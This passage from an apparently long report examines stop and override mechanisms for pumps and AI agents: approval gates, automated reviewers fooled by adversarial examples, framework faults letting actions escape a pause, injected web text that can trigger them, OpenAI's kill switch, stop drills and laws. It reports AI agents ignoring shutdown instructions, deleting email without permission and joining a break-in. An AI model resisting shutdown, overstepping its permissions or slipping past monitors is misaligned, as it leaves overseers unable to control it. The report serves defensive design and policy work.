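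The successful judges seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others reacted more strongly to striking events. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that tested job applicants. Managers who overruled the test results more often hired people who left sooner.

A good override of a pump would also use information the pump doesn't measure. A nurse who sees blood in a surgical drain or finds a loose cable knows more than the controller, but one who remembers a frightening case from last week does not. Designers could ask people to give a reason when they override a system, and later check which reasons were right. The override should take effect before the person types anything, so that the request for a reason doesn't delay it.

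The judges and managers were predicting what other people would do. This evidence has limited relevance when a patient overrides her own treatment, because her right to refuse doesn't depend on how well she predicts the outcome.

### Warning, practice, a second reviewer and a hold

The simplest way to help people take over is to warn them earlier. In a driving simulator, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally drove worse. A pump can give much more notice when it is approaching a limit, as with an alarm for a doubled dose. But a cable comes loose without warning, and if early alarms are usually false, nurses will learn to ignore them, much as the testers learned to click "approve".

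Practice helps people handle rare faults. The FDA suggests training in which people experience automation failures, missed alerts and their own complacency in a simulation, which is probably more convincing than a lecture. Regular manual work on real patients would also maintain skill, but those patients' blood pressure would be less steady, so simulators seem better for pumps. For colonoscopy, scheduled examinations without AI are easier to justify, at least for doctors whose results are as good without it, as the experienced doctors' results were in Norway.

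In Anthropic's experiment, the success rate of auto mode, an automated second reviewer, stayed the same however long the session lasted. Adding the human testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

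The automated reviewer also makes mistakes when people try to fool it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples that were deliberately harder than ordinary use. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

When auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This fallback sends the hardest cases to a person, the reviewer who did worst in the experiment. It may still be reasonable, because a person who rarely gets a request is likely to read it more carefully. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests to run single actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people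 supervise better when an agent asks them a few substantial questions instead of hundreds of small ones.

None of these measures prevents mistaken overrides, but the temporary hold suggested earlier for patients' objections can make them much less harmful. During a hold, the system waits in a safe state until a person decides. Suppose nine of every ten overrides are mistaken and the correct one gains 20 points. If each override ended the treatment permanently and each mistake lost 5 points, the ten together would lose 25 points. If each override only held the treatment for ten minutes, each mistake lost 1 point, and the reviewer then decided correctly, the ten would gain 11 points. A hospital could then let anyone at the bedside press the button without first judging whether that person is right.

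When a competent patient objects, the clinician can use the hold to explain the risks and end the treatment safely, but not to overrule the patient.

A hold works only if the system has a safe state to hold in. A norepinephrine pump can keep its current rate for ten minutes, and an agent can leave a command unexecuted. A car traveling at 70 miles per hour can't safely pause until a person decides, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when the driver doesn't respond.

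## Stop mechanisms for AI agents: placement, testing and legal authority

An AI agent may depend on a model on one company's servers, programs on another company's servers, and accounts with a dozen outside services. A stop button may control only one of these.

### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to tidy her mailbox and to check with her before deleting anything. The agent writes a short program to delete old newsletters, misjudges what counts as a newsletter, and runs the program on 3,000 emails without asking. The program deletes five emails a second, and she types "stop" after it has deleted 400.

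Her message is a *stop request*, which works only if the agent reads it, interprets it correctly and acts on it. If the agent reads new messages only between steps, it won't read hers until its program finishes in almost nine more minutes, which is too late to stop it.

A request to stop can also fail because the agent interprets it too narrowly, for example as applying to this folder but not the next one. In the compaction experiment described earlier, the agent lost the user's instruction to wait when it summarized the conversation. Mint's *Dodgy aides* reported that some models in a third party's tests did not shut down even when explicitly told to.

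An *enforced stop* takes away something the agent needs in order to act, such as computing power, network access or a password. It works regardless of what the agent understands or decides, but it can interrupt the work at a bad moment, such as after the agent has deleted a folder but before it has saved the copy. An agent that receives a request to stop can finish the copy first and report what it has done.

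It therefore seems best to combine them. The system signals the agent to wind down, then cuts it off after ten seconds whether or not it has finished, much as a category 1 stop lets a machine brake before its power is cut. The researcher should also be able to skip the ten seconds, because this agent would delete another 50 emails in that time.

### What each layer leaves running

An enforced stop can act at several layers, and each one leaves something running.

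| What the researcher cuts off | What this prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access to the AI model | New decisions | The deletion program, which doesn't need the model |
| Running programs and queued actions | Further steps from the agent's computer | Requests the mail service has already accepted |
| The agent's password or access token | New logins | Sessions that are still open, and other accounts |
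| Helper agents | Work the agent has delegated | Any helper missing from the list |
| Rules and jobs at outside services | Automatic actions on their servers | Nothing new, but the deleted emails stay deleted |

Cutting off the model here would not save any emails, because the mistake is in the program the model wrote, and that program can run without the model. Ending the program stops the deletions, unless a scheduled job restarts it a minute later.

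Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox works even if the researcher can't find the program. But some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, which may take an hour. The agent may also have created a mail filter that deletes newsletters as they arrive. The filter runs on the mail company's servers, so it would keep deleting them after she uninstalled the agent.

Helper agents are harder to stop because each may have its own job, login and helpers. Limiting how many helpers an agent can start, and how far those helpers can delegate, makes it easier to find them all. A central list also has to include agents that nobody meant to connect. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Stopping one agent's job would have left the others running.

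An outside service can sometimes enforce a stop without help from the agent's operator. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In one respect this is the strongest place for a stop, because it doesn't depend on how many copies of the agent exist or who runs them. But a service can protect only itself, and the agent's requests may look like ordinary use by a customer with a valid password.

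The order of the steps also matters. Perez describes an oil train that an engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, using hand brakes and air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

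An operator who withdraws every password an agent uses could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if that also disables the program that restores deleted files. For the mailbox, it would be better to block outgoing actions first, then find the helpers and scheduled jobs, while keeping a separate login for recovery. The logs should stay intact throughout, because without them nobody can tell which emails to restore.

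### Six frameworks that did not pause everything

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, software that handles routine matters such as calling the model, running tools and waiting for approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the stop functions in six widely used frameworks did what their names imply. He wrote small test programs that involved no AI model, so the results concern the frameworks alone. A framework passed if:

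- no action that should wait took effect while a person was deciding;
- a rejected action never happened;
- each action happened at most once after the agent resumed;
- nothing further happened after the user had seen that the run was cancelled or had timed out.

No framework passed on every point. The main fault involved actions run in parallel. Suppose an agent decides in a single step to close a customer's account, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the account is closed. The framework pauses the closure and requests a person's approval, but the email still goes out. If the person then rejects the closure, the customer has already been told that the account is closed.

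| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes |

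A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework allows an answer. The last column also depends on details an operator can't see. In Python, for example, the same tool could stop cleanly or keep running after cancellation, depending on how the developer configured it.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. Developers using LangGraph could therefore avoid the leak by never scheduling an irreversible action in the same step as an approval, provided the model doesn't choose the schedule.

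In ten tasks written to make the problem possible, GPT-4o combined an action that needed approval with another action in 14 percent of the runs that counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent, and Llama 3.3 averaged 8 percent but reached 90 percent on one cleanup task. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time the model produced the risky combination.

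These rates are weak evidence of how often the fault would appear in everyday use. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault stayed hidden. Newer models may also plan differently. But developers can't rely on a model to keep making changes one at a time, because malicious text in a web page or email could induce the risky combination, as Khan showed.

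His fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that every outside action has to pass through. It holds actions while a person decides, and blocks rejected actions, duplicates and any action from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation he had measured on all six frameworks. In a customer-service benchmark, agents using it finished their tasks, and it blocked no legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each change.

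This is strong evidence that the faults are fixable, though Khan was testing his own product. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate. The researcher's deletion program would bypass the gate if it had its own connection to the mail service. Khan describes ways to force network traffic through the gate, but they don't cover other routes, such as files that several programs share.

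Replacing the framework may not be enough. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine designed to resume long tasks reliably after a crash. It didn't repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still went ahead during a pause. (Temporal's documentation doesn't promise otherwise.)

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI has built an enforced stop at the model layer for its own research. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes the system, called Control Room. Every research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which the job must present with each request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses further requests once a researcher or a monitoring system has told Control Room to end the job.

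OpenAI says this takes at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. The company wants to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which can be far longer. In the Hugging Face case, as Perez recounts, OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Even an instant stop would have made no difference there, but better monitoring might have.

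The 35-second figure also covers only model output. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after it loses permission. A program that an agent has already started could therefore continue, like the one in the mailbox. Stopping such programs needs another mechanism, so 35 seconds is not the time until all effects end.

Control Room's placement is still a clear improvement on asking each job to stop itself, because a faulty job, or an agent that has taken over its job, can't keep using the model by ignoring the instruction. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, model output also stops if Control Room goes offline. This is a good safe state for research, where an outage mostly wastes time, but it could be dangerous if a hospital depends on the agent.

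OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Control Room covers internal research. The company says its customer-facing systems already have their own tools for shutting models down.

### Who should build the stop and who should use it

In the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide this work between several organizations. They ask developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system, so that the agent can't argue with them or switch them off. They cite similar advice from Singapore's regulator, which recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with.

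Developers should also offer options between full operation and shutdown. An operator could slow the agent, pause it, isolate it from sensitive systems, or redirect it without abandoning the task. For the mailbox, it might be enough to block deletions and let the agent keep sorting emails.

Like the temporary hold described earlier, a graduated response makes a mistaken intervention less harmful. But choosing the right level takes judgment, and a fast failure leaves no time for that. If an agent is deleting a database, the operator shouldn't have to try slowing it down first. A reasonable rule is to begin with the strongest stop that is safe, then relax it as people learn more.

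Bengio and colleagues let the *deployer*, the organization that puts the agent to use, decide what should trigger each response. This makes sense, since a hospital and a newsletter publisher face different risks. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reversing its effects. According to the report, this may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both.

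Making both the deployer and the platform responsible for stopping an agent is a weak point. If an agent damages a customer's files overnight, the deployer may assume that the platform will isolate it, while the platform waits for the deployer's permission. A contract should name one organization that has to act first and say what it may do without asking. The report also recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent, since an operator who relies on the agent's own account may never learn of a problem.

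### A stop drill

The best way to find these gaps is a *stop drill*, a rehearsal in which people stop a working agent and check what keeps running. The drill should use a copy of the real system with dummy accounts, so that a failed stop does no damage.

The team first has to decide how fast the stop must be. If the researcher could tolerate losing 500 emails and the agent deletes five a second, the agent has to stop within 100 seconds of the first wrong deletion. If she needs 60 seconds to notice the problem and 20 to find the right control, the mechanism has 20 seconds to stop the agent, so one that takes 35 seconds would be too slow, however reliable it was.

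The agent should then begin a task that includes parallel actions, a helper agent, a scheduled job and a change at an outside service. The agent starts doing something wrong at a time the person on duty doesn't know in advance. After the human criterion, the next three pass criteria are close to Khan's.

| What to check | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| The person on duty | Notices the problem and uses the right control within the limit, without help |
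| Actions awaiting approval | None takes effect before the decision, and no rejected action ever does |
| Actions after the stop | None takes effect once the control reports that the agent has stopped |
| Resuming | No completed action happens again |
| Helpers and scheduled jobs | None acts during the next 24 hours |
| The state left behind | No half-finished change, and the logs and recovery login still work |
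| Restart | Only an authorized person can restart the agent, and earlier restrictions still apply |

The team should check the results in the outside services' records, because the agent's own log may show that it has stopped while a helper it never recorded is still sending emails. If a test message arrives in a dummy inbox after the stop, the team should trust that evidence over a green light on the control panel.

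One successful drill proves little if the fault depends on timing. A fault that appears in 3 percent of runs has a 74 percent chance of escaping ten drills and about a 5 percent chance of escaping 100. Software can repeat the technical part of a drill hundreds of times overnight, so the team should reserve people's time for the parts that involve noticing and deciding. Deliberately triggering the dangerous cases, such as an approval in the same step as an email, is also more efficient than waiting for them to occur.

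The people who must use a stop mechanism deserve as much attention as its software. Perez recounts how Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though it worked and anyone could have used it without expertise. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Staff who have never stopped an agent, and who fear being blamed if they are wrong, may hesitate for just as long.

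### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping an AI system depends on institutions as much as on technical controls. Someone needs the authority to order a stop, evidence that justifies it, and a technical way to carry it out. He tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms.

Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his method. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the other 1,400 separately, following fixed instructions. For each incident, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system involved and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. He also excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

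Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80 percent. This figure alone does not show that most harmful AI systems have no usable stop.

| What Perez's classification found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use | 506 | 42% |
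| The technical means did not exist | 126 | 10% |

By this count, just over half of the incidents had no available stop, a much smaller majority than 80 percent. The count also depends on the least reliable part of the classification. The two AI systems agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents, compared with 80 percent on whether a stop had occurred. Perez replies that he generally resolved close cases against his own argument, so the true share could also be higher.

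Perez counts a stop as "available" if someone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. This broad definition includes a court order that takes three months, which would be useless to the researcher whose emails will be gone in ten minutes.

The figure of 506 also depends on how Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as cases of missing legal authority, although he accepts that reliably screening such content in advance isn't technically feasible. A reader could reasonably move many of these cases to the last row.

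The database also understates how often stops succeed. If stops prevented nine of every ten harms and nobody reported those nine, the database would contain only the tenth. Some harms also happen too fast for anyone to react. Perez counts a fatal 2016 Tesla crash as a case without a stop because nothing interrupted the car before it hit a truck.

The study is more informative about who or what stopped the systems. Companies, courts, regulators and infrastructure providers were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cutoffs inside the system for only 32. This supports Perez's claim that a switch is rarely enough on its own.

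It offers much less guidance on AI agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles or robots. Law was the main gap overall, but among these more autonomous systems, the technical means was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was missing. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. The data also end before the break-in at Hugging Face. The overall finding about law therefore doesn't show that the engineering for agents is finished.

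### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, and only three of those provide a way to stop one in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's law on AI. The others mostly deal with suspending a service or restricting who may use it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt the systems with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them "to a halt in a safe state." The Act also requires deployers to suspend a system in some circumstances. Regulators can restrict or recall products, but no public authority has the power to operate the stop mechanism itself.

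The requirement for a safe state is valuable because an off switch alone would not protect a patient who depends on the system. But the Act doesn't define what a safe state is for a given system. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes an agent that tidies a mailbox. And a provider might satisfy the text with a button that stops the model while helpers and scheduled jobs continue.

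The duty isn't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

The United States has no comparable law. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted any rules on stopping AI systems as of October 4, 2026. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions disengaging AI systems but is voluntary. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September has no provision on stopping AI systems.

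The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would change this. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary of homeland security could issue an order under the act after an incident such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by limiting access or disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government a switch, and would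 preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied.

The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The company would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These thresholds exempt small developers, but they may also exclude the kind of case that prompted the bill. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental and being tested internally, and a model without customers might not meet the conditions.

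In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it very unlikely that government officials could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

The first objection is right about emergency orders. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible, so an official wouldn't have known which company to order. But the bill's duty to maintain a working stop doesn't depend on an official acting quickly, and it may be more useful than the emergency orders. The proposed fines, which Reason reports would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, would give companies a strong reason to comply. Thierer's second worry is a good reason for the law to require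 drills with published results, because a company could then show that it does better than the minimum.

Governments can already force a stop without a dedicated law, but clumsily. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the order, trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited, and restored worldwide access on July 1. A proportionate order is possible only if somebody has built the means to carry it out, which supports the bill's list of partial measures.

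A stop order can also be wrong or too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An appeal process is therefore worth having, but the system should stay stopped during the appeal if it could cause irreversible harm.

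None of the 40 documents gives a complete account of how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. Aviation has better answers. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. The order had no end date, and airlines could fly each aircraft again only after completing the corrections the FAA specified.
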